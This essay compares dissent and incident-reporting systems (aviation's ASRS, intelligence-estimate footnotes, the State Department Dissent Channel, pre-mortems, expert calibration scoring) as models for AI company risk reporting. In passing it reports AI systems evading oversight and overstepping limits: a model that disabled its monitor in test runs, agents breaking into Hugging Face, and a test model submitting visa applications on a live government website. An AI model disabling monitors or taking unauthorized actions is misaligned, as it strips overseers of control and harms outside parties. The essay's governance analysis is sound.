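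Some of what AI researchers know does fit the aviation model. "The model disabled its monitor in four of 50 tests" describes an event, and an engineer at another company could learn from it without knowing who ran the tests. The researcher's opinion of whether the model is safe to release is different because it concerns one model and one decision.

A reporter's identity is much harder to hide in an AI risk report than in an aviation report. NASA can delete the airline and aircraft number from a report about a garbled clearance, and pilots can still learn from it to ask the controller to repeat the clearance. If a custodian deleted the model's name from a warning about its release, the board would not know which release to stop. The custodian therefore has to leave the name in, which could narrow the possible reporters to perhaps only eight people who have tested that model.

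Destroying identification strips, as NASA does, would also do more damage to a record of forecasts than to a record of mistakes. Nobody needs Accascina's name to learn from his mistake, and he confessed partly because nobody could hold the confession against him later. Without names, a researcher's forecasts would lose the track record that helps readers decide how far to trust them. She could also exaggerate a danger to delay a rival team's launch without damaging her reputation. But a custodian who has destroyed the names can't leak them or hand them to a court.

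### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Most proposals to bring the aviation model to AI concern incidents, not opinions. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, inspired partly by ASRS. FAS argued that the federal government was the natural place to collect information scattered across the country and many industries, and that many agencies already know how to handle sensitive data.

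ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run the hub. The case for NIST resembles the case for NASA, since NIST has technical expertise and good relations with industry but is not a regulator. ARI also expected employees to report "credible dangers" to the hub, so its proposal comes closer than most to collecting risk judgments.

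Companies began designing their own version of ASRS after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presented a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others. They wanted organizations to share security incidents and near misses confidentially, because what a company learns from a failure often stays inside that company, as happened before the TWA crash. The announcement cites ASRS as a model but describes it as a system for analyzing flight accidents, which are among the few events ASRS excludes.

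Accascina supports the analogy but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organizations would run SAFE, with governments and standards bodies as observers. He worries that companies might treat embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, and proposes keeping the reports confidential while making the lessons public by default.

SAFE also gives companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Its backers expect the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information to be enough, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies the immunity that makes pilots willing to report. He added that controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public often learns of an AI incident only when a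 company chooses to disclose it.

This is a serious objection to immunity for companies. It has less force against protecting an employee who makes an honest mistake, and the aviation waiver mainly helps individuals such as pilots and mechanics.

Legislators could also require companies to report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends requiring reports of near misses, investigating serious cases independently and testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for candid early disclosure. Kara notes that, according to state officials, even the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold.

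*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the compulsory removal of identities, and suggests a similar approach for the AI Act. To protect privacy, the paper favors broad categories over written narratives. Categories would make re-identification harder, but they would also remove the explanations that make ASRS reports useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument for separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. It warns that without a separation of roles, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them.

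Medicine's experience is a reason not to copy aviation too quickly. In The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009), the physician Robert Wachter praised the checklists and teamwork that hospitals had borrowed from airlines but called the hospitals' "unquestioning embrace" of incident reporting a mistake.

The US government has since begun developing its own reporting process. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report them to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Unless Michael's design includes a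 neutral recipient, companies will have to report incidents to a government that can also give them orders, much as pilots did under the FAA's program in 1975.

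## Dissent in United States intelligence and diplomacy

Intelligence analysts and diplomats, like AI researchers, often have to judge what is hidden or still to come, whereas pilots report things that have already happened. The US government has two long-standing ways of recording analysts' and diplomats' disagreements. In a National Intelligence Estimate, an agency dissents under its own name while its analysts stay unnamed. In the State Department's Dissent Channel, diplomats sign their names, but only a few senior officials are supposed to see them.

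### How an agency dissents

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a security question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the agencies produced one at the time. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, managed the draft. Experts from each agency commented on it and then met to argue over the wording. Any agency that failed to persuade the others could write a dissenting footnote. The agency heads then approved the text at a meeting chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA.

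The estimate was the director's, and the other agency heads could not outvote him. But Sherman Kent, who chaired the council's predecessor from 1952 to 1967, wrote that they could dissent "of their own accord" in footnotes to the director's text. Anthropic's staff have no comparable right, because the company decides whether its Risk Report includes a critic's objection.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

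In September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Estimates typically took three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in 19 days. The council skipped its usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman later told the committee that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus" because "there was nobody out there with different views." Three agencies dissented from parts of the estimate.

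The main dispute was over aluminum tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought it probably did not. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with Energy, and argued in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) that Iraq most likely wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. It pointed to the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes and how little they had done to keep the purchases secret.

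| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | Probably not | No compelling case |

According to the estimate, "most agencies" saw the attempts to buy the tubes and other equipment as compelling evidence of a revived enrichment effort. That was true only because the council also counted the National Security Agency and the government's imagery agency, which collect intelligence but do not analyze material from every source. The four agencies that do such analysis were evenly split. A count of AI staff opinions could mislead in the same way if it gave people who had never tested a model the same weight as those who had.

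Energy rejected the centrifuge theory but accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program, as it had in its September 13 technical note, *Iraq* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2002). Only INR doubted that Iraq was reviving the program. INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious," but the council printed this in an annex on page 84. Someone who read only about the alleged deal with Niger on page 24 would not have known that an agency disbelieved it.

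The estimate also omitted at least one disagreement. The Air Force's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the claim that Iraq was developing a small drone mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. An INR analyst also disagreed with the estimate on the drone, but his bureau did not join the footnote. When the committee's staff asked him why, he said it was "probably an example of the speed of the process." A missing footnote therefore did not prove that an agency agreed, just as a missing answer in Anthropic's survey did not prove that an employee thought the model was below the threshold.

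The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) concluded that the evidence found after the invasion supported Energy and INR's dissent about the tubes. INR had also been right to doubt that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, a claim Energy had wrongly accepted.

President George W. Bush apparently heard about the disagreement before the war. The National Journal (2006) reported that he received a one-page summary in early October 2002 stating that Energy and INR believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration, according to *Alluminium tubes*, a copy of the newspaper's 2004 investigation. The United States still invaded in March 2003. The dissent had reached the president, but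 the system could not make him give it more weight than the majority view.

### The public version

On October 4, 2002, three days after the agencies approved the classified estimate, Tenet published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The committee compared the two and found that the white paper made the agencies sound more certain and more united than they were.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
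|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons program | "We judge" that all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical weapons stockpile | "Little specific information," but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminum tubes | Energy disagrees that they are for centrifuges | "Some" specialists disagree |
| Small drones | The Air Force disagrees about their main purpose | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons |

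The white paper also added the words "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to the classified version's judgment about Iraq's ability to deliver biological agents.

The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper said he had told his staff to avoid "we" because nobody had decided which part of the government would publish it. This is plausible, because he gave that advice in May, months before any senator had asked for an estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the historian John Prados likewise points to a July draft of the white paper. But avoiding "we" doesn't explain why the paper also dropped the uncertainty. The committee found that a 1998 white paper on Iraq's weapons had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests."

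The council had a better reason for leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story even if it was building centrifuges. But the white paper had already revealed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out Energy's name therefore did little to keep the cover story from Iraq, and it hid from Americans that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts. The white paper also omitted the Air Force's dissent entirely, although the Air Force had primary responsibility for technical analysis of drones.

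The committee concluded that leaving out the names gave readers "an incomplete picture of the nature and extent of the debate." Similarly, a board that reads "some staff disagree" in an AI company's risk report cannot tell whether the critics work in sales or built the safeguard in question.

A custodian could describe the critics' expertise without naming them, but that can expose them. Suppose a report states that three of the four people who tested a safeguard expect it to fail. Their manager would know that each of the four had a 75% chance of being a critic. On the illustrative figures used earlier, each would face an expected cost of $300,000, not far below the $400,000 cost of speaking by name. An intelligence agency largely avoids this problem, because readers can tell from "Energy disagrees" where the expertise lies without learning which of the department's analysts disagreed.

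### How far an agency protects its analysts

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them to change their assessments of Iraq's weapons. None said yes. Their answers are fairly strong evidence against open threats but weaker evidence against subtler influence, because an analyst who had given in to it would have had to admit a serious professional failure to the committee.

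Some people did complain, but only in confidence. Richard Kerr, whom Tenet had asked to review the intelligence on Iraq, said that several individuals had told his team informally that repeated questions from policymakers felt like pressure. None of the team members would give the committee those individuals' names. As a custodian, Kerr's team kept its promise, but it had not learned enough to make the complaints useful. Kerr could not say whether they came from people who worked on intelligence about Iraq's weapons. A custodian needs to ask follow-up questions when someone speaks, because nobody else will be able to ask them later.

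Belonging to an agency only partly protected individual analysts. An INR analyst told the committee about a dispute over a speech on Cuba's biological weapons research. He had e-mailed the CIA that INR "did NOT" concur with the text an under secretary of state had proposed. The under secretary obtained the e-mail, called the analyst to his office and, by the analyst's account, berated him. Six months later the under secretary asked the analyst's new office director to take him off his subject. The analyst kept his job and his subject, but his supervisors told him to limit his contact with the under secretary's office. One of them described his choice of words as "entirely inappropriate," although the analyst said he had made most of his changes to the text only to remove classified material.

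The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a nonprofit that had publicized the experts' doubts about the tubes, reported that several government analysts also felt pressure not to speak publicly. If the white paper left out their agency's dissent, they had no safe way to correct the omission.

An AI company cannot copy this system directly. The director of the CIA could not fire the Energy Department's analysts, because they worked for the energy secretary, but every team at an AI company ultimately works for the same chief executive. If a risk report named the safeguards team as the dissenter, colleagues would know who was on the team, and the chief executive could replace its leader or merge it into another group.

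The nearest equivalent would be an outside evaluator such as METR, with a right to print its dissent in the company's own risk report. The dissent would then come from a named institution whose staff the chief executive cannot fire. But it would express METR's view, which might differ from that of the company's researchers.

### Reforms after Iraq and the 2025 removals

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 moved responsibility for the estimates from the head of the CIA to a new Director of National Intelligence. The act also required a process for alternative analysis, in which analysts test a different explanation of the same evidence. The new director had to name someone to counsel analysts and look into complaints of politicization.

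The CIA had already tried the last of these ideas when it created an ombudsman for politicization in 1992 as an "independent, informal, and confidential counselor" for analysts. In June 2002, the agency published a paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda that its Near East office had not agreed to. Four days later, the ombudsman received a confidential complaint that the paper was misleading because it did not make the office's lack of agreement clear. The complainant could bypass the managers who had approved the paper, but the ombudsman reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, so the complaint stayed inside the CIA.

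In 2007, the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set common standards for analysis. Analysts must explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. The 2015 version also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "very unlikely" (5% to 20%) and "unlikely" (20% to 45%). Similar ranges would have improved Anthropic's February survey, whose lowest option covered everything below 50%.

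These standards help readers understand a judgment, but they do not protect the people who deliver an unwelcome one. In April 2025, the National Intelligence Council assessed that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's activities in the United States. President Donald Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members. The FBI dissented in part because its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

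In May, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working with the president to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Critics accused her of politicizing it herself. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

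The timing supports the critics' suspicion but does not prove Gabbard's motive. An outsider would need to see specific examples of biased work to judge her account. Whatever her reasons, the episode shows that leaving analysts' names off an assessment does not protect the people who lead them. Everyone knew who ran the council, and the council was part of Gabbard's office. The FBI's dissenters worked for another agency, but Collins and Langan-Riekhof were in much the same position as safety leaders at an AI company, whose chief executive can read their conclusions and fire them.

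### The rules of the Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel is for individuals. It grew out of the politics of the Vietnam War and a wider effort to modernize the department, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In November 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and it reached the press while they were still collecting signatures. President Richard Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signers. The department did not fire them, and it formally created the channel in April 1972.

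The department may have created the channel to hear dissent, to keep it out of the newspapers, or both. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, by the journalist Kai Bird, describes a 1971 New York Times story that suggested the channel was meant to curb leaks.

The U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998) limited the channel to American employees of the department and its sister agencies, excluding contractors, retirees and foreign staff. A message had to concern an important question of foreign policy that its author could not raise fully and in time through ordinary channels. Complaints about fraud or broken rules went to the inspector general instead. The channel is unusually relevant to AI staff because it exists for people who think a lawful decision is a mistake.

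The author did not need a supervisor's approval. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on long-term strategy, received the message and sent copies to five people:

- the Secretary of State
- the Deputy Secretary
- the Under Secretary for Political Affairs
- the Executive Secretary
- the chair of the Open Forum, a staff group that promotes alternative views and monitors the channel

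The head of Policy Planning could also show the message to other senior officials, with regard for the author's wishes. An ambassador or another senior officer had to authorize any message sent from an embassy, so the author's own boss might well see it. The custodian was therefore part of management, and the names went straight to the people whose policy the author was criticizing. This offers little to a diplomat who fears the Secretary, though it suits one who trusts the Secretary but worries about colleagues.

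In return, Policy Planning had to acknowledge the author's message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The Congressional Research Service (2017) listed the same deadlines. OpenAI's policy does not require a similar reply to the substance of a disagreement, since its compliance team mainly reviews whether the right people considered the issue.

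The department also banned reprisals. Supervisors could not hold a message against its author in a performance evaluation, and officials who retaliated or revealed an author's identity to unauthorized staff could lose their jobs. The inspector general investigated violations.

### The Kabul cable

The best-known test of these rules began on July 13, 2021, when 23 Americans at the US embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They warned that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops completed their withdrawal, due by August 31. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation and start registering Afghans who had worked with the United States.

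The Taliban took Kabul on August 15. The signers had been right about the danger, but the collapse came even sooner than they had warned. Fewer than 30 working days had passed since they sent the cable, so the department could have met its usual deadline for a substantive reply and still answered too late.

Blinken read the cable. Berndt and Holzer quote his testimony to a Senate committee later that year, in which he said, "I factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions." It is hard to say what he did differently as a result. The White House announced an operation to evacuate Afghan allies on July 14, the day after the cable, so officials must have been planning it already. The cable may have sped up that work, but it did not prevent the chaos of the August evacuation.

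The Wall Street Journal revealed the cable's existence within days of Kabul's fall. In March 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed the cable and the department's reply. Blinken refused to hand over the cable because he thought doing so would deter future dissenters. The department offered a briefing and a written summary. McCaul considered these inadequate and threatened to hold Blinken in contempt of Congress.

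That May, the department offered to let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the cable with the signers' names removed, and then extended the offer to the rest of the committee. McCaul accepted the compromise and suspended the contempt proceedings.

The compromise was close to confidential attribution, although only for legislators, who could read what the embassy's staff had written while the department kept the names. McCaul did not need to know who the 23 were to ask whether Blinken had ignored a warning, so removing the names hardly hindered his inquiry. But nobody had agreed on this arrangement in advance, and reaching it took almost two years and a threat of contempt. An AI company's auditor could face similar demands from a court and would do better to separate the names from the text at the start.

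### Whether dissent cables change policy

Berndt and Holzer write that the State Department's archives held 404 dissent messages by the end of 2023. Diplomats sent almost nine a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. Berndt and Holzer maintain that the messages have an impact, for example by prompting policy reviews or shifting timelines. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel for these messages. They may well be right, but the recent messages that would support them are still classified.

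Outsiders are more skeptical. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public examples that dissent messages "may rarely impact foreign policy." *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of federal dissent channels by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, also found few public success stories. Bird wrote that the channel was dying only 13 years after it began.

The public examples are a skewed sample, though, because diplomats have more reason to leak a message that failed than one that changed the Secretary's mind. The department could help settle the question by publishing how many messages it received each year and how many led to a change in policy, without naming anyone. An AI company that set up a similar channel could publish these figures from the beginning.

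Some diplomats have been punished for dissenting. In 1971, before the channel formally existed, staff at the US consulate in Dhaka sent a telegram protesting Washington's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. Their consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed it. US policy did not change, and Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had Blood recalled.

In January 2017, diplomats drafted a dissent memo against Trump's order barring entry to citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, responded with what The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* called "a thinly veiled threat" to the diplomats. The State Department's rules allowed it to discipline its own officials for reprisals, but not the president's spokesman.

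### The channel in 2026

The U.S. Department of State's written rules still provide for the Dissent Channel. Its *Post Organization* (2026), a staff manual chapter revised in April, says that employees may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty." A September revision by the department exempts Dissent Channel messages from its review of employees' public communications.

Other parts of the system look weaker. The Open Forum monitored the channel under the 1998 rules, but the U.S. Department of State (2025) has listed the manual's section on it as "currently under review" since April 2025. New employees no longer hear about the channel in orientation, according to New York Times reporting relayed in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*.

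The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), which represents diplomats, has also lost its union status. In The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026), AFSA counted 43 substantive changes to the Foreign Affairs Manual's personnel rules since early 2025, made without official consultation. One removed the standard that similar offenses should receive similar penalties. Without it, a diplomat who suspects that the department punished her for dissenting will find it harder to argue her case by comparing her penalty with her colleagues'. John Dinkelman, AFSA's president, told Lawfare that fear of retaliation for candid advice is "going to close people down."

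The department's response to a dissent channel cable in March 2025 gives some reason for that fear. Hundreds of diplomats and aid officials signed the cable, which opposed the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable Urging Rubio to Stop*. They argued that the freeze on aid had already caused irreparable harm to millions of people and was leaving "power vacuums that malign actors are eager to fill." The government closed the agency despite their objections.

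AFSA later gave ten of the officials behind the cable an award for constructive dissent, and The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026) printed their names. One winner said in the same journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the cable existed. When management holds both the message and the names, a leader can deny that anyone objected, and the dissenters can contradict him only by leaking the message or coming forward themselves. An outside custodian could confirm that the message existed, and how many people had signed it, without naming any of them.

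## Pre-mortems and structured expert judgment

A diplomat who uses the Dissent Channel has to decide to object, and the officials who read her message know that she objected. In a pre-mortem, the leader asks the whole team for objections at once. Before the work starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed, and each member writes down why. In structured expert judgment, experts state numerically how uncertain they are about a quantity, and an analyst gives more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers.

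### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein set out the method in a two-page magazine article. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that projects often fail because people keep their reservations to themselves during planning, when the team could still act on them. His procedure has five steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader tells everyone that the project has failed spectacularly.
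3. For a few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally leave out as impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others follow in turn until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

An engineer who says in an ordinary meeting that a safeguard will fail is criticizing the colleagues who built it. A pre-mortem starts with the leader declaring that something has failed, so an engineer with no reasons to write down looks unhelpful or unimaginative. McKinsey Quarterly's *Premortems* likewise describes how the exercise makes pointing out flaws safe and even admirable.

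Klein's examples suggest that pre-mortems can change what people are willing to say. At one very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. That would probably be hard to raise tactfully in a normal planning meeting.

Another team was building software for military planners. One member had sat silently through a lengthy kickoff meeting, but in the pre-mortem he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers then revealed that they already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Klein chose these cases to promote his method, and they don't show how often a pre-mortem turns up nothing useful.

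### The 30% claim

Klein cites one study in support of the method, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%." Many management articles repeat the figure.

The research doesn't support the word "correctly." Collins points out in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 understands the danger no better if the extra three are far-fetched.

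The psychologists varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or uncertain. Certainty mattered more than timing. People explaining an event presented as certain wrote longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes. This implies that, in a pre-mortem, saying "the safeguard failed" matters more than saying "it is now next June." A leader who softens the announcement to "suppose the safeguard might fail" may lose most of the benefit.

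### Confidence, risks and changes to the plan

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in 2010 by asking 178 university students to evaluate a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student worked under one of five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, or a control. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

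This is evidence that a pre-mortem changes minds, but lower confidence makes a team's judgment more accurate only if the team was too confident to begin with. It is also unclear whether the students' confidence recovered because they had fixed real weaknesses in the plan or just because they felt better after writing down some answers.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large effect (0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gives some reason to think people could do a pre-mortem alone and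 send their answers to a custodian.

*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes an experiment with 111 auditors from a large accounting firm, in which a pre-mortem produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did.

The most relevant experiment for AI developers used a real engineering case. Gallop and Bischoff had 101 experienced program managers and engineers review a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. About half the participants used a pre-mortem and the rest brainstormed. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes. They were also more likely to spot the unexpected problems that had occurred in the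 actual project.

This test has a big advantage over the studies of confidence, because some of the right answers were known from history. But with teams of that size, it compared only about ten teams per technique. The historical problems also came from a torpedo, a kind of weapon engineers had been building for generations.

Teams that identify a risk may not act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, such as too many levels, but few teams simplified their games. An AI company could similarly list a dozen ways a release might go wrong and add a monitor for each, without seriously considering a smaller release.

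Pre-mortems may also encourage people to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems lowered their confidence and made them more likely to explain an imagined failure this way, but no more likely than other participants to take action to improve their results. Participants worked alone on their own goals, so the finding may not carry over to a team reviewing a company's plan. Still, if most of a safety team's reasons for an imagined failure begin with a competitor or a hostile government, the leader should ask what the team itself got wrong.

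Long-term evidence from real projects is scarcer. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy facilities, examined 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The reviewers credited the method with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. The review was in-house and the site already liked the practice, so it is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment, but it shows that engineers at a hazardous site found the exercise worth repeating.

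### What a list of reasons leaves out

Suppose a safety team holds a pre-mortem before a model's release and six of its ten members write that the monitor missed an attack. The board wouldn't know whether they consider this likely, because the leader told them to assume a failure. An employee who thinks a missed attack is very unlikely could write the same sentence as one who expects it. The lowest option in Anthropic's February survey had a similar problem.

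The ambiguity also protects the employees. Anyone whose manager complains about a gloomy answer can reply that the exercise required one. In the cost model, a pre-mortem lowers the chance of retaliation but not the chance of identification, because people read their reasons aloud. The hypothetical employee would say what she thinks in front of her manager only if this excuse cut the chance of retaliation from 20% to 2.5%.

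In Klein's version of the pre-mortem, the manager is in the room and is the first to read out a reason for the imagined failure. A manager who reads "I ignored the testers because I wanted to make the date" gives everyone else permission to be blunt, while one who blames a power cut strongly hints that they should not bring up the schedule.

The manager also keeps the list. Klein's procedure doesn't require the manager to show it to anyone else, explain which items led to a change, or preserve it in case one of the failures happens. This is fine for an ordinary project, where the manager usually wants it to succeed as much as anyone, but it is a poor safeguard when the manager would rather launch on time than hear that the launch is dangerous.

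A custodian could fix much of this by collecting the answers privately, circulating one combined list without names and keeping a dated copy. It could then ask each employee to estimate how likely each failure is. Employees who give estimates can no longer say they were only going along with the exercise, so this second step needs more protection than the first. The board also needs some way to tell whose estimates to trust.

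### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to do this. In his version of structured expert judgment, known as the classical model, experts answer test questions as well as the client's questions. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not.

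Cooke recalls in *Building on Foundations* (2021) that applications of structured expert judgment began at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical center, and that nuclear work in the 1990s especially influenced how the methods developed. That work led to *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), a handbook for the European Commission on quantifying the uncertainty in mathematical models. The European Food Safety Authority still teaches the method. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) lists a course on it among several that drew 149 participants in total.

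Experts typically give the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity, according to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. Suppose an engineer is asked how many of 1,000 simulated attacks a monitor will miss, and she answers 2, 10 and 60. She thinks there is a 5% chance of fewer than 2 misses, an even chance of fewer than 10, and a 95% chance of fewer than 60.

Her three numbers divide the possible results into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true answers to many such questions should fall into those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how far her results are from that pattern:

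I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2 × N × I)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in each interval, sᵢ is the share that did, and N is the number of test questions. The distance I is zero if the two sets of shares match, and an interval containing no answers adds nothing to the sum. χ² is a chi-square random variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

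If an expert answers ten questions and the results fall 1, 4, 4, 1 across the intervals, the shares are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The distance is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable exceeds that value about 83% of the time, so the expert scores 0.83. If the results fall 4, 1, 1, 4, the distance is 1.36, multiplying by 20 gives 27.3, and the score is about 0.000005.

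| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

Expert C is very overconfident. The true answer fell outside C's 90% ranges eight times out of ten, when it should have done so about once. Expert D's ranges contained every answer, perhaps because D made them very wide. An estimate that the monitor will miss between zero and 900 attacks out of 1,000 would be of little use to a board.

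### From scores to weights

To deal with experts like D, Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the range of plausible values. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and ignore anyone below it. The analyst then scales the remaining products to add up to 100% and uses them as the experts' weights. The panel's combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

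Suppose A, B and C have information scores of 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 0.83, 0.20 and 0.000015, so A gets about 81% of the weight, B gets 19% and C gets almost nothing. C gave the narrowest ranges, but that precision can't make up for such a low calibration score.

The weights can change a risk estimate greatly. Suppose seven of eight employees put the chance of a serious failure at 1% and the eighth puts it at 40%. A plain average is about 6%. If the eighth employee has A's calibration score, the others have B's, and all eight have the same information score, the weighted average is 22%. Swapping the two calibration scores makes it 1.7%.

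But A and B differ by only two answers out of ten. Two results that fell just inside A's ranges instead of just outside them increased the calibration score eightfold, which is a large change to base on two questions. More questions would help, although employees won't answer hundreds of them. The combined number can also hide the most important fact, that one person who knows the system thinks the risk is 40 times higher than everyone else does. A board should see all eight estimates next to any average.

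### Who can see the names

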